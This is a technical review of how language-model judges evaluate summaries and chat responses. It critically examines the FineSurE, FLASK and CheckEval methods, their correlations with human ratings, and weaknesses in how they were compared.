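No single dataset had human labels for both tasks, so Song and colleagues used two. One was FRANK, which Pagnoni and colleagues published with their error types. It contains 2,250 summaries from five systems on CNN/DailyMail and four on XSum. Three crowd workers decided whether each of the 4,942 sentences was factual and, if not, chose one or more types of error. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. It was only 0.39 on the type of error, even though Pagnoni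 and colleagues calculated it only for sentences that all three workers had called wrong.

REALSumm provided the labels for key facts. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and summaries of them from 25 systems. They wrote about 10.5 key facts per article, based on its single reference summary. Four crowd workers then marked which of these facts each summary contained. For each article, the researchers discarded the worker who disagreed most often with the majority. The remaining workers reached an alpha of 0.66, though discarding workers this way probably raised that figure.

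One reference in REALSumm is about Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto. A summary by BART, a 2019 model, contains seven of the 13 key facts on the reference's list, giving it a completeness of 54%. Four of the seven come from the reference's first sentence: Bayern beat Porto, won 6–1, won in the Champions League and won on Tuesday. The summary omits that Bayern reached the semi-finals, which lowers its completeness as much as omitting the megaphone that a player used in the celebrations.

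REALSumm didn't record which summary sentences contained key facts. For the conciseness test, Song and colleagues therefore had three annotators label the sentences.

### A tie on faithfulness

On FRANK, the judge classified single sentences with a *balanced accuracy* of 86.4%. This is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it passes, so a judge that passes everything gets 50%. The next table gives summary-level Pearson correlations with the human scores, which Song and colleagues calculated across all summaries at once rather than averaging over articles.

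| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, key facts from people | 0.833 | 0.688 | 0.505 |
| FineSurE, key facts from GPT-4 | not affected | 0.571 | 0.438 |
| QAFactEval | 0.841 | not tested | not tested |
| G-Eval, original prompts | 0.841 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| G-Eval, adapted prompts | not tested | 0.301 | 0.284 |
| G-Eval, adapted prompts and key facts from people | not tested | 0.546 | 0.453 |
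| ROUGE-1 | 0.324 | 0.484 | 0.387 |

Song and colleagues' results don't support their claim that FineSurE significantly outperforms question-based methods on faithfulness at all levels. Of the question-based methods, QAFactEval has a slightly higher Pearson correlation than FineSurE, and UniEval ranks the systems slightly better, with a correlation of 0.983 compared with 0.950 for FineSurE. G-Eval has the same Pearson correlation as QAFactEval and ranks the systems as well as FineSurE does.

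FineSurE has the practical advantage of identifying the faulty sentence and explaining the fault. Song and colleagues say that none of the existing methods could be tested on single sentences. But Fabbri, Wu and colleagues describe how SummaC, an older entailment-based method with a correlation of 0.828 in the same comparison, scores each summary sentence before averaging, so it would have made a useful comparison at the sentence level.

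All the faithfulness correlations are probably too high, because FRANK mixes two collections with very different error rates: 92% of its XSum summaries contain an error, but only 43% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries do. A score based only on which collection a summary came from would have a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the summary contains an error. The per-sentence figure has the same problem. Flagging every XSum sentence and passing every CNN/DailyMail sentence would give a balanced accuracy of about 80% if each faulty CNN/DailyMail summary had one faulty sentence, and less if some had more.

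Pagnoni and colleagues had warned about this and recommended partial correlations, which remove the influence of the system and the collection. ROUGE-1's correlation with faithfulness on FRANK is 0.14 by their method and 0.32 in Song and colleagues' calculation. QAGS's partial correlation was only 0.06. Song and colleagues report no partial correlations for FineSurE, so we can infer little from its 0.833 about how well it can compare two summaries from the same collection.

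### Naming the error

The judge named the type of error correctly in 42.2% of cases, averaged over the seven types. Guessing would give 14.3%, and a BART model trained on FRANK's labels reached 29.1%. Accuracy ranged from 63.7% for entity errors to 19.4% for linking errors. The crowd workers often disagreed with each other about the type, so even a very good judge couldn't match their labels closely.

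The categories don't seem to help the judge find errors. With Llama3-70B as the judge, asking only whether the source supported each sentence gave a balanced accuracy of 92.9%, while the full prompt with nine categories and reasons gave 92.0%. So the longer prompt is worth using only if someone needs to know what kinds of errors a system makes, and at 42% it is not very reliable for that.

These results are from 2024, and even then GPT-4o was a better judge than GPT-4-turbo. It reached a balanced accuracy of 91.8% on single sentences and named the right type of error in 52.6% of cases.

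### How much the list of key facts contributes

FineSurE is far ahead on completeness and conciseness, but the comparison favors it. The human completeness score is the share of REALSumm's key facts that people found in a summary, and FineSurE answers questions about the same key facts. SemiAutoQAPyramid had the same advantage.

G-Eval is given only the article and the summary, and its original prompts don't cover completeness. Song and colleagues used its coherence score in place of completeness and its relevance score in place of conciseness. Coherence concerns organization, so a well-organized summary that omits half the key facts should still score well on it. Even ROUGE-1, which only counts matching words, does better than G-Eval on completeness. It compares the summary with the reference from which the key facts come.

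Song and colleagues respond to this concern in an appendix. They rewrote G-Eval's prompts to ask directly for a completeness or conciseness score from 1 to 5, which slightly lowered the correlations. They then replaced the article in the prompt with the human key facts, and the correlations rose to 0.546 and 0.453. FineSurE's correlations were still higher, and they conclude that its separate answers assess summaries more precisely than a single score.

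The results support a weaker conclusion, because giving G-Eval the list of key facts closed about three fifths of its gap with FineSurE on completeness and almost three quarters on conciseness. FineSurE still leads by 0.14 on completeness and 0.05 on conciseness. Some of that lead may come from G-Eval's five-point scale, which can't track a percentage closely. In one example, people found eight of ten key facts in a summary and FineSurE found seven, while G-Eval gave the summary 2 out of 5 for completeness.

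Separate answers make the scores more repeatable. When Song and colleagues ran each method three times with the same judge, agreement between the runs was 0.91 for FineSurE's conciseness score and 0.76 for G-Eval's. On completeness, it was 0.85 for FineSurE and 0.80 for G-Eval.

### Who decides what is a key fact

Song and colleagues define completeness as the inclusion of all key facts from the source. In their tests, however, the list of key facts contains what a news editor chose to put in an article's highlights. This is also true when GPT-4 extracts the key facts, because it takes them from the reference summary. Using GPT-4 saves the work of splitting up the reference summary, but somebody still has to write it.

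Song and colleagues think that people should ideally write the list of key facts, because priorities differ between fields. A summary of a medical consultation should include all the symptoms and the recommended treatment, while a summary of a sales call needs the customer's issue and the action to take. Even people in the same field may disagree. *Artemis* (2020) cites an early observation that, in the Pyramid method, the number of content units keeps growing as more people summarize the same text. The number would soon level off if everyone considered the same facts important.

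The choice of key facts affects conciseness as well as completeness. If the list for the Weir Street article omits the shop owners' objection, a summary that includes a true sentence about it loses points for padding, even though many readers would consider the objection important.

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), with Song as corresponding author, tried to make the choice more systematic. Their dataset, MSumBench, uses FineSurE's three scores and covers news, government reports, medical papers, booking conversations, meetings and interviews, in English and Chinese. For each field, they studied human-written summaries, or human labels where there were no summaries, and derived about five to seven kinds of essential information. These include decisions, proposals and opinions for meetings, and treatment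 and prevention for medical papers.

GPT-4o then proposed key facts from the source document and discarded those that fitted none of the categories. Three models voted on whether each remaining fact was useful, accurate and in the right category. In 75% of comparisons, two experts preferred the resulting lists to those that GPT-4o-era methods had produced without categories. The experts' agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.48).

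This removes the dependence on a single editor, but the categories describe what summaries in a field usually contain. Min, Lee and colleagues point out that two readers of the same medical paper may need different summaries, one about clinical treatment and the other about how a disease spreads. A fixed list for medical papers can't serve both readers equally well.

Even with a list of key facts, the judge still has to recognize which ones are missing from the summary. FineSurE's yes-or-no answers on REALSumm agreed with the human answers with an alpha of 0.65, about the same as the agreement among the remaining crowd workers. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes changing one fact in the source instead of searching the summary for it, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds". The test measures how far this change lowers the probability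 that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The drop should be large if the summary states the original fact and small if it doesn't.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary stated a fact and the other omitted it. When one summary of each kind was chosen at random, the method gave the one with the omission a higher omission score in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. The best alternative, a small entailment model that compared the fact with the summary, scored 64%. But when they subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, their method's figure fell to 59% to 62%, so much of the signal seems to come from the source's wording. Their test also starts from a fact somebody has already selected, and they explicitly leave that selection out of scope.

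### Sentences that mix true and false claims

FineSurE's faithfulness score marks each whole sentence as correct or faulty. Min, Krishna and colleagues wanted to avoid this practice with FActScore. They found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Suppose a summary has three sentences with five claims each, and three of the fifteen claims are false. FineSurE's faithfulness score is 0% if each sentence contains one false claim, and 67% if all three are in the same sentence. The share of correct claims is 80% in both cases. A sentence-level score thus depends partly on how the writer divides the text, which puts summarizers that write long sentences at a disadvantage. But a reader who wants to quote a sentence needs all of it to be true, and the claim-level score doesn't show how many sentences are entirely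 true.

Checking whole sentences also makes small errors easier to miss. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labeled as faithful or not, roughly half from MSumBench and half from TofuEval, a collection of dialogue summaries. A model split the sentences into claims, about five per sentence, and five judges checked every claim against the source. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had marked faithful, and in 9.8% of those from MSumBench.

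The judges were also often wrong. The researchers inspected ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed an error in four from one and five from the other. One sentence referred to "Resolution 20-0386", while the source had 21-0386. If these small samples are typical, about 5% of the sentences that people marked faithful contain an error of this kind, and any errors that at least one judge missed would raise that share.

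A model that splits a sentence into claims can state one that the sentence doesn't make, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou counted an error as confirmed only if the sentence expressed the rejected claim. Splitting also creates about five times as many questions to answer. Another problem is that FActScore weights all claims equally, so a wrong resolution number would count as much as a wrong account of what the resolution does.

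### Sentence-level checking in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept the sentence as the unit and changed how they check it. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) starts from FineSurE's first prompt but gives the model one summary sentence at a time, which improved the results. The model then learns from the explanations it generated that led to the correct label. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) applies FineSurE with GPT-4 to long summaries by a small Llama model. Between 79% and 87% of the sentences were faithful, with no clear trend as the source context grew from 1K to 8K.

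*Faithful by Design* (2026) uses the same formula with a checker that needs much less compute. It evaluates 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small entailment model estimates the probability that the trial record supports each sentence, and the faithfulness score is the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. The method doesn't identify error types or explain its judgments. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) adopts FineSurE's other two scores and notes that they don't directly assess faithfulness. For example, a summary can include every key fact and still contain false details.

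The judges' scores matched human scores less closely on newer tests than on FRANK. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on FRANK, but only at 0.61 on the English part of MSumBench, where most of the summaries come from 2024 language models. Qwen-2.5-72B, the best of the four judges on MSumBench, reached 0.67. On Chinese summaries, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. Correlations for completeness were higher, at 0.65 to 0.74 in English, which fits the idea that finding a given fact in a short summary is easier than checking a sentence against a long source.

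Zhang, Feng and Zhou measured how often five models made errors when judging single sentences. One annotator labeled the sentences of 100 summaries from four collections without seeing the models' answers. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. All five are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers expect that stronger models may be more reliable.

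Errors in the human labels make further progress hard to measure. Before MSumBench, members of the same group built a dataset called UniSumEval, in which annotators saw a model's verdict on each sentence before giving their own. When two experts rechecked a sample, the annotators' labels had a balanced accuracy of only 80%, and 95% of the wrong labels matched the model's verdict. For MSumBench, annotators instead saw Llama-3.1-70B's arguments for and against the sentence being faithful, along with its review of both. The accuracy of their labels rose to 93%.

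Labels for whole summaries have a different weakness. In principle, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou found that people often accept a summary if most of it is correct. In HaluEval, one of their four collections, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. The researchers reviewed 25 of these summaries and confirmed that 24 of the 27 flagged sentences were false or unsupported. A judge that catches such errors disagrees with the human labels, so its measured accuracy can fall even as its checking improves.

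## Choosing which skills to score for each instruction: FLASK

FineSurE can score every summary on the same three criteria because all summaries have the same purpose. The instructions people give chat assistants vary much more. A sum needs a correct answer, a LinkedIn profile needs clear organization, and a poem needs some originality. Scoring all three on the same skills would produce some scores with little or no meaning, such as logical correctness for the poem or originality for the sum.

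Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, deal with this by keeping a fixed list of twelve skills but scoring each response on only the three that matter most for its instruction. They group the skills under four broader abilities:

| Ability | Skill | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Logical robustness | Reasoning without contradictions or overlooked special cases |
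| | Logical correctness | A correct final answer, where there is only one |
| | Logical efficiency | No redundant steps |
| Background knowledge | Factuality | Accurate facts, backed by evidence |
| | Commonsense understanding | A correct grasp of how the everyday world works |
| Problem handling | Comprehension | All the instruction's requirements met, including implicit ones |
| | Insightfulness | Original ideas or interpretations |
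| | Completeness | Enough breadth and detail |
| | Metacognition | Awareness of what the model can't know or do |
| User alignment | Readability | Clear organization |
| | Conciseness | No unnecessary information |
| | Harmlessness | No bias, and attention to risks to the user |

The test set contains 1,740 instructions from 122 datasets, including school mathematics, coding problems, chess puzzles and attempts to provoke harmful answers. About 40% come from four collections of general requests to chat assistants. Each instruction has a reference answer. Where the original dataset had none, Ye and colleagues used a response by GPT-4, which is also their main judge.

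GPT-4 also selects the three most essential skills for each instruction, using the instruction, the reference answer and the twelve skill definitions. At first Ye and colleagues set no limit on the number of skills, and GPT-4 assigned general ones such as readability and comprehension to most instructions. They settled on three so that readability would be scored when the task is to write a profile but not when it is to solve a logic problem. They also shuffle the definitions each time, because GPT-4's choice depended partly on their order.

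Human labellers accepted 95% of the selected skills in a sample of 200 instructions. They judged only the skills GPT-4 had picked, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 missed a more important one. People may also agree with a choice they have seen, as UniSumEval's annotators did with a model's verdicts.

### Scoring one response

Ye and colleagues give an example of an instruction that calls for metacognition. The user states that bitcoin has risen in value for twenty years and asks what this tells us about the next twenty, which nobody can know. Suppose the other two skills are logical correctness and comprehension, and a model replies that bitcoin will keep rising because it always has.

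Each skill has its own rubric for scores from 1 to 5. For metacognition, a confident answer to an uncertain question gets 1, an attempted answer that includes an acknowledgment of uncertainty gets 4, and a refusal to answer that includes an explanation gets 5. The reply about bitcoin gets 1 for metacognition. It probably gets 1 for logical correctness as well, but its comprehension score could be higher because it addresses the question.

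The question is also based on the premise that bitcoin has existed for twenty years, although it dates from 2009. A response that repeats this mistake is not penalized for factuality unless factuality is one of the three skills scored. Limiting the number of skills keeps irrelevant scores out of the results, but it can also lead an evaluator to overlook a real fault.

The judge scores all three skills in a single reply. It receives the instruction, the reference answer, the response and the three skill descriptions, and comments on each skill before giving any scores. Ye and colleagues tell it to keep the scores independent of each other to try to prevent the halo effect.

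Some descriptions make this harder by combining several qualities in one scale. A 5 for factuality requires both accurate information and reliable evidence or citations. A response that is accurate but cites nothing doesn't clearly fit any of the five marks, so two careful judges could score it differently. A 5 for harmlessness requires the response to be unbiased and to state the risks of the instruction. Separate yes-or-no questions would show which part the response failed.

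FLASK then averages the scores by skill, by subject and by difficulty. Two models can be compared on one skill because they answered the same instructions. Comparing two skills of the same model is less informative because the averages come from different sets of instructions. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.86 for readability and 3.77 for logical correctness, but the instructions that need correct reasoning may be harder.

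### FLASK-Hard and its subquestions

GPT-4 also rates the difficulty of each instruction from 1 to 5, according to how much specialist knowledge it needs. FLASK-Hard consists of 89 instructions at the highest level. In one expert-level question, a nightclub manager ignores repeated safety warnings, the pier under the club collapses, and 28 people die. The model has to decide whether the manager's failure to act is enough for a manslaughter conviction.

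For each of these instructions, Ye and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate more specific criteria, in the form of up to five subquestions related to the instruction's three skills. They then removed duplicates and irrelevant questions by hand. A subquestion for the nightclub case might be whether the response explains when a failure to act can count as manslaughter. These subquestions are an early form of the checklists that later researchers generate for every request, except that the judge scores each one from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no.

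The scale for subquestions is also stricter than the skill scales. A response as good as the reference answer gets 4, and only a better one gets 5. On the skill scale for logical correctness, a completely accurate answer gets 5 even if it is no better than the reference.

The 89 instructions produce only 267 skill scores per model, spread unevenly over twelve skills, so the averages for single skills are unreliable. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can affect them. The published averages for harmlessness are consistent with a sample of only twelve responses. On that skill, the open model Vicuna scored 2.67 and the similar WizardLM scored 5.00, although the two were only 0.31 apart on the full test set. A few bad responses to provocative prompts would be enough to produce such a gap.

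### Agreement with ten human labellers

To test the judge, Ye and colleagues recruited ten students from KAIST, a Korean university, who scored responses to 200 of the instructions. The responses came from GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna and Alpaca, with the models' names hidden. Three labellers scored each response on the three selected skills, using the same descriptions and reference answers as the judge. They took more than four minutes per query on average, compared with about two seconds for GPT-4.

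Agreement varied widely between skills. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the three labellers and for three runs of GPT-4 with some randomness, and the Pearson correlation between GPT-4 and the labellers:

| Skill | Labellers with each other | GPT-4 with itself | GPT-4 with labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
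| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.747 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.223 |
| All twelve skills | 0.488 | 0.835 | 0.732 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that skills such as readability are more subjective than logic or knowledge. That is plausible, but the responses also differed little in readability. GPT-4 gave all four models an average readability score of at least 4.4, and such uniform scores lower alpha just as they lower kappa. An earlier version of the paper reported an alpha of 0.473 for the labellers on readability, which is also a reason for some caution about the very low figure.

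The labellers hardly agreed on comprehension, although GPT-4 scored it consistently from run to run. This result is more of a problem, because GPT-4 selected comprehension more often than any other skill. A detailed description of each mark was evidently not enough to give the labellers a common standard.

Repeated runs of one judge also make the scores look more stable than they are. Alpha across all skills fell from 0.835 for repeated runs to 0.471 when Ye and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 as judges. Claude gave the weaker models higher marks for logical thinking, possibly because it missed errors that GPT-4 caught. Different judges can also agree and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with people.

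### Three skills or one overall score

FLASK's main claim is that scoring separate skills brings a judge closer to people than asking for one overall score. Ye and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 also give each response a single mark from 1 to 5. They copied that mark to all three skills and compared it with the labellers' scores. The resulting Spearman correlations were:

| What GPT-4 was asked for | Reference answer supplied | Correlation with labellers |
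|---|---|---|
| One overall score | yes | 0.641 |
| Three skill scores | yes | 0.680 |
| Three skill scores | no | 0.516 |

For this judge, the reference answer mattered more than dividing the score into skills. Dividing the score raised the correlation by 0.039, while removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.164, about four times as much. One overall score with a reference answer was also clearly better than three skill scores without one.

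Even the small gain from scoring skills separately may come partly from how the comparison was made. Copied marks can't reflect differences between skills, and some skills receive much higher scores than others. Vicuna averaged 4.65 for readability and 2.57 for logical correctness. If the correlation pools all the skills, as the single figure suggests, a judge can improve it just by scoring readability higher than logic, without getting better at telling good responses from bad. Calculating the correlation within each skill would remove this advantage, but Ye and colleagues report such figures only for the skill scores, not for the overall score.

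The gain also depends on the judge. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, scoring skills separately did not improve Pearson correlation. A weaker model may not apply the more detailed descriptions well enough to benefit from them.

The effect of the reference answer is also hard to interpret, because the labellers saw the same reference answers as GPT-4. If a reference contains an error, both may mark down a response that gets the point right, which raises their agreement. The comparison therefore doesn't separate how much of the 0.164 comes from better judgments and how much from a shared standard. FineSurE's completeness score had the same kind of advantage.

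A reference could still help, since a judge that can't solve a mathematics problem itself can often tell whether a response matches the solution. For a request with no single good answer, such as a poem, a reference may help less or even lead the judge to penalize a different but equally good response. Ye and colleagues don't report the effect separately for these kinds of instruction.

GPT-4 wrote the missing reference answers and later compared other models' responses with them. Ye and colleagues say that in early experiments GPT-4 consulted the reference without relying on it fully. But the large drop without references shows that they strongly influence its scores, so a mistake in one of GPT-4's own answers could easily affect how it scores other models.

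GPT-4 may also have scored familiar writing higher. In the earlier version of the paper, it rated GPT-3.5 above Bard on ten of the twelve skills, but the labellers preferred Bard on four of those ten, including factuality and logical correctness. Ye and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5 higher because of its style. If so, splitting the score into skills didn't remove the bias.

### Making the answers wordier

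Judges often prefer longer responses, even when the extra words add nothing. Ye and colleagues tested whether more specific criteria reduce this tendency. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite its responses to FLASK-Hard at greater length while keeping the content. They then counted how often GPT-4 gave the longer version the same score as the original.

GPT-4 changed its mark most often when it gave one overall score, less often when it scored skills, and least often when it answered subquestions. Ye and colleagues conclude that finer criteria make a judge more robust to superficial changes. This is plausible, since padding has little bearing on a criterion such as whether the final answer is correct.

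But the conditions favored the finer criteria. Ye and colleagues left completeness and conciseness out of the skill scores because both should depend on length. The prompt for the overall score, however, told GPT-4 to consider the response's "depth, creativity, and level of detail". Part of the difference may therefore come from asking GPT-4 to reward detail only when it gave an overall score.

A second difficulty is that the subquestions also lowered scores overall. If most responses already get 1, their scores can't fall, and a longer version of a bad answer will often get 1 again. A judge that gave every response a 1 would be perfectly robust by this measure, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

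For example, suppose a judge picks its marks at random. If it uses all five marks equally often, two versions of a response get the same mark 20% of the time. If 60% of its marks are 1s and each of the other four marks makes up 10%, their marks match 40% of the time (0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40), so the measured robustness doubles although the judge is no better.

Ye and colleagues don't publish how often each score occurred, so we can't tell how much of the apparent robustness comes from scores clustering at the bottom of the scale. The averages suggest that the ordinary skill scores were not all low. On FLASK-Hard, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.30 for logical correctness, between 3.1 and 3.8 for most other skills, and 4.75 for readability, near the top of the scale. The subquestions are harder to assess because their strict scale makes a 5 rare and pushes more scores into the lower part. Reporting the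 direction of the changes, or correcting the matches for chance as kappa does, would have separated real robustness from a lack of variation.

The appendix has another comparison of length and scores, using the average response lengths of twelve models. Longer responses correlated with higher scores for completeness (0.74) and insightfulness (0.76) and lower scores for conciseness (−0.73), but the correlation with logical correctness was only 0.15. Ye and colleagues take the low figure as evidence that scoring skills separately reduces the bias towards length. The evidence is weak because it covers only twelve models, and a better model may write longer answers for good reasons. Length also correlated with harmlessness (0.54), perhaps because longer responses included more warnings or because GPT-4 rewarded their length.

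### The 2023 rankings and later uses

The published rankings compare models from mid-2023 and are now only of historical interest, but they show differences between skills that an overall score would have hidden. Vicuna, an open model trained on GPT-3.5's responses, scored only 0.21 points below GPT-3.5 for readability but 1.20 points below it for logical correctness. GPT-4 scored highest for most skills, but it was also the judge and had written some of the reference answers.

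FLASK's skills partly reflect the models of 2023. Whether a question calls for metacognition depends on what a model can do, and Ye and colleagues used GPT-4's abilities at the time as the standard. They counted questions that needed other senses, such as whether the model likes the taste of pizza. They expected that more capable models might require a different list of skills. They also limited the test to single instructions in English, so it doesn't cover skills such as remembering what a user said earlier in a conversation.

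Xu, Shi and colleagues extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Their method, *MultiSkill*, also chooses which skills to score based on the instruction. Other researchers have reused FLASK's human scores to test new judges, paying less attention to how GPT-4 selected the skills. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses 2,001 responses to the 200 instructions that people scored. On this set, GPT-4's original scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the human scores, somewhat below the 0.68 that Ye and colleagues report. The newer GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.

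*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a machine-translated version of FLASK for testing judges in other languages. It takes the most common of the three human scores as the correct one. The labellers agreed little on skills such as comprehension, so the correct score will sometimes depend on which three people scored the response.

The human and GPT-4 scores in FLASK are also unevenly distributed. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) includes FLASK among five datasets rated from 1 to 5, all with an average rating above 3. So if scores on FLASK-Hard are mostly low, this comes from its difficult instructions and strict subquestions and isn't typical of FLASK as a whole. On the full set, an overly lenient judge is the greater concern, since it will often match the human score without examining the response closely.

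## Breaking a broad quality into yes-or-no questions: CheckEval

In FLASK, the judge scores each skill from 1 to 5. CheckEval, by Lee and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions instead of a scale. People divide a dimension such as fluency into parts, a language model helps turn the parts into a few dozen questions, and a judge answers the same questions for every text.

Lee and colleagues want different judges to give the same text the same score. They suspect that ratings from 1 to 5 prevent this because a single dimension covers several criteria, which each judge can weigh differently, and because nothing clearly separates adjacent marks such as 3 and 4.

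### From fluency to 35 questions

SummEval's definition of fluency rules out formatting problems, capitalization errors and ungrammatical sentences that make a summary hard to read. Lee and colleagues split it into four *sub-dimensions* and wrote one *seed question* for each, shortened here:

| Sub-dimension | Seed question |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Are the formatting and capitalization correct? |
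| Grammar | Is every sentence grammatical? |
| Completeness | Is every sentence complete? |
| Readability | Is the summary easy to read? |

A yes answer always counts in the summary's favor. The researchers kept the seed questions fairly general because very specific ones led the model to write variants that strayed from the original point.

GPT-4o then adds questions in two ways. *Diversification* covers other aspects of the sub-dimension, while *elaboration* breaks a seed question into narrower ones. In Lee and colleagues' example, the seed question asks whether all words are spelled correctly. Diversification adds a question about whether all sentences are complete, and elaboration adds one about whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. Both methods start from the seed questions. The model doesn't elaborate the diversified questions, which would move further from what people wrote.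 For fluency, diversification added 11 questions and elaboration added 24.

The example also shows how duplicates arise, since the diversified question is identical to the seed question for completeness. In the last step, *filtering*, GPT-4o therefore removes questions that repeat each other or belong to another dimension. Lee and colleagues say it also removes questions for which a yes wouldn't mean better quality, but this criterion appears only in their diversification prompt, not in their published filtering prompt. Filtering reduced the fluency questions from 39 to 35. The four lists for SummEval contain 113 questions in total, and the four for Topical-Chat contain 105.

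The score for a dimension is the share of yes answers. SummEval's experts gave a summary containing the words "camera camera camera" 1.7 out of 5 for fluency. If the repetition made it fail seven of the 35 questions but its capitals, names and punctuation were fine, it could still score 0.80. The answers show what is wrong with the summary, but a fault that ruins a sentence can lower the score no more than a few small slips do.

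### Why people choose the sub-dimensions

Lee and colleagues found that a model left to choose the sub-dimensions often departed from the benchmark's definitions, for example by mixing coherence with fluency. A question on the fluency list about whether each sentence follows from the last would penalize well-written sentences in a poor order. SummEval's experts scored the two qualities separately, so the checklist would then measure something different from the human ratings. Lee and colleagues therefore had only people choose the sub-dimensions. They don't report how much worse the model's choices performed.

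Human control didn't always make the questions match what raters judged, either. For groundedness in Topical-Chat, the human raters marked whether a reply used the supplied fact. None of CheckEval's five seed questions covers this directly. One is whether the reply uses key information from the conversation, and others are whether it addresses the previous statement and avoids contradictions. A reply could pass most of them without using the fact.

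The seed questions for relevance have a similar problem. Two of the five are about whether the summary uses the source's terminology and key phrases, although a summary can select the right content and express it in other words. No seed question mentions redundancy, which counts against a summary under SummEval's definition.

### Twelve judges and two rival methods

Lee and colleagues tested CheckEval with twelve judge models, all from 2024 or earlier. Nine were open models with between 7 and 123 billion parameters, and three were versions of GPT-4. They compared CheckEval with two methods that rate text on a scale, G-Eval and a newer one. They ran G-Eval with one answer per text instead of 20 samples.

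That method comes from *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025). It borrows a technique from educational psychology, in which students explain a task to themselves to learn it better. The model is given G-Eval's instructions for a dimension and explains what they mean and how they relate to prior knowledge. This explanation becomes part of the prompt for every text. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, SEEval raised the average Spearman correlation on SummEval from G-Eval's 0.487 to 0.524. Wu and colleagues also describe SEEval as 20 times more efficient, but that is because G-Eval samples 20 answers and SEEval doesn't. Without sampling, G-Eval takes about as long as SEEval.

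The next table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings across Lee and colleagues' twelve judges, with the lowest and highest judge in brackets:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.52) | 0.48 (0.11 to 0.64) |
| SEEval | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.64) |
| CheckEval | 0.48 (0.41 to 0.55) | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.65) |

CheckEval's main advantage is that it rarely does very badly. Nearly two thirds of its average gain over G-Eval on SummEval comes from three judges that perform poorly with G-Eval. Mistral-Small rises from 0.18 to 0.45, GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50, and Llama3.1-8B from 0.24 to 0.41. The other nine judges gain 0.04 on average. With Mistral-Large, the best judge for all three methods on SummEval, CheckEval reaches 0.549, SEEval 0.538 and G-Eval 0.517. Someone with a strong judge can therefore expect only a small improvement.

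Even that small lead depends on who runs the comparison. Wu and colleagues report 0.564 for SEEval with a version of Mistral-Large, above CheckEval's best result. The SEEval figures for Topical-Chat also appear to contain a copying error, because Mistral-Small and Llama3.1-8B have identical results to four decimal places on all four dimensions. Without these two judges, CheckEval's average lead over SEEval falls from 0.08 to about 0.04.

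CheckEval requires a judge to answer more questions than G-Eval does, so Lee and colleagues tested whether G-Eval would match it if given more computation. Averaging three G-Eval answers per reply on Topical-Chat left the correlation at 0.639. But they tried this only with Mistral-Large, where G-Eval was already within 0.01 of CheckEval, so the test is weak evidence about the judges with which G-Eval had failed.

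### Where CheckEval loses

On Topical-Chat, G-Eval does better than CheckEval with Mistral-Small (0.58 to 0.47) and slightly better with Qwen2.5-72B (0.62 to 0.59). On the human judgments collected for QAGS, which concern only factual correctness, G-Eval has the higher Spearman correlation with three of the twelve judges. On SummEval, CheckEval's average over the four dimensions is higher than G-Eval's with every judge, but the separate dimensions look very different:

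| Dimension | G-Eval, average correlation | CheckEval, average correlation | Judges with which CheckEval does better | CheckEval, alpha among large judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 | 0.52 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 | 0.88 |

The checklist clearly helps with coherence and fluency, though most judges do better on relevance when they give a score directly. The seed questions about terminology may be partly responsible, but relevance is also hard to divide into yes-or-no questions. One seed question asks whether the summary covers all the critical points of the source. To answer yes or no, the judge still has to decide which points are critical and weigh them all at once.

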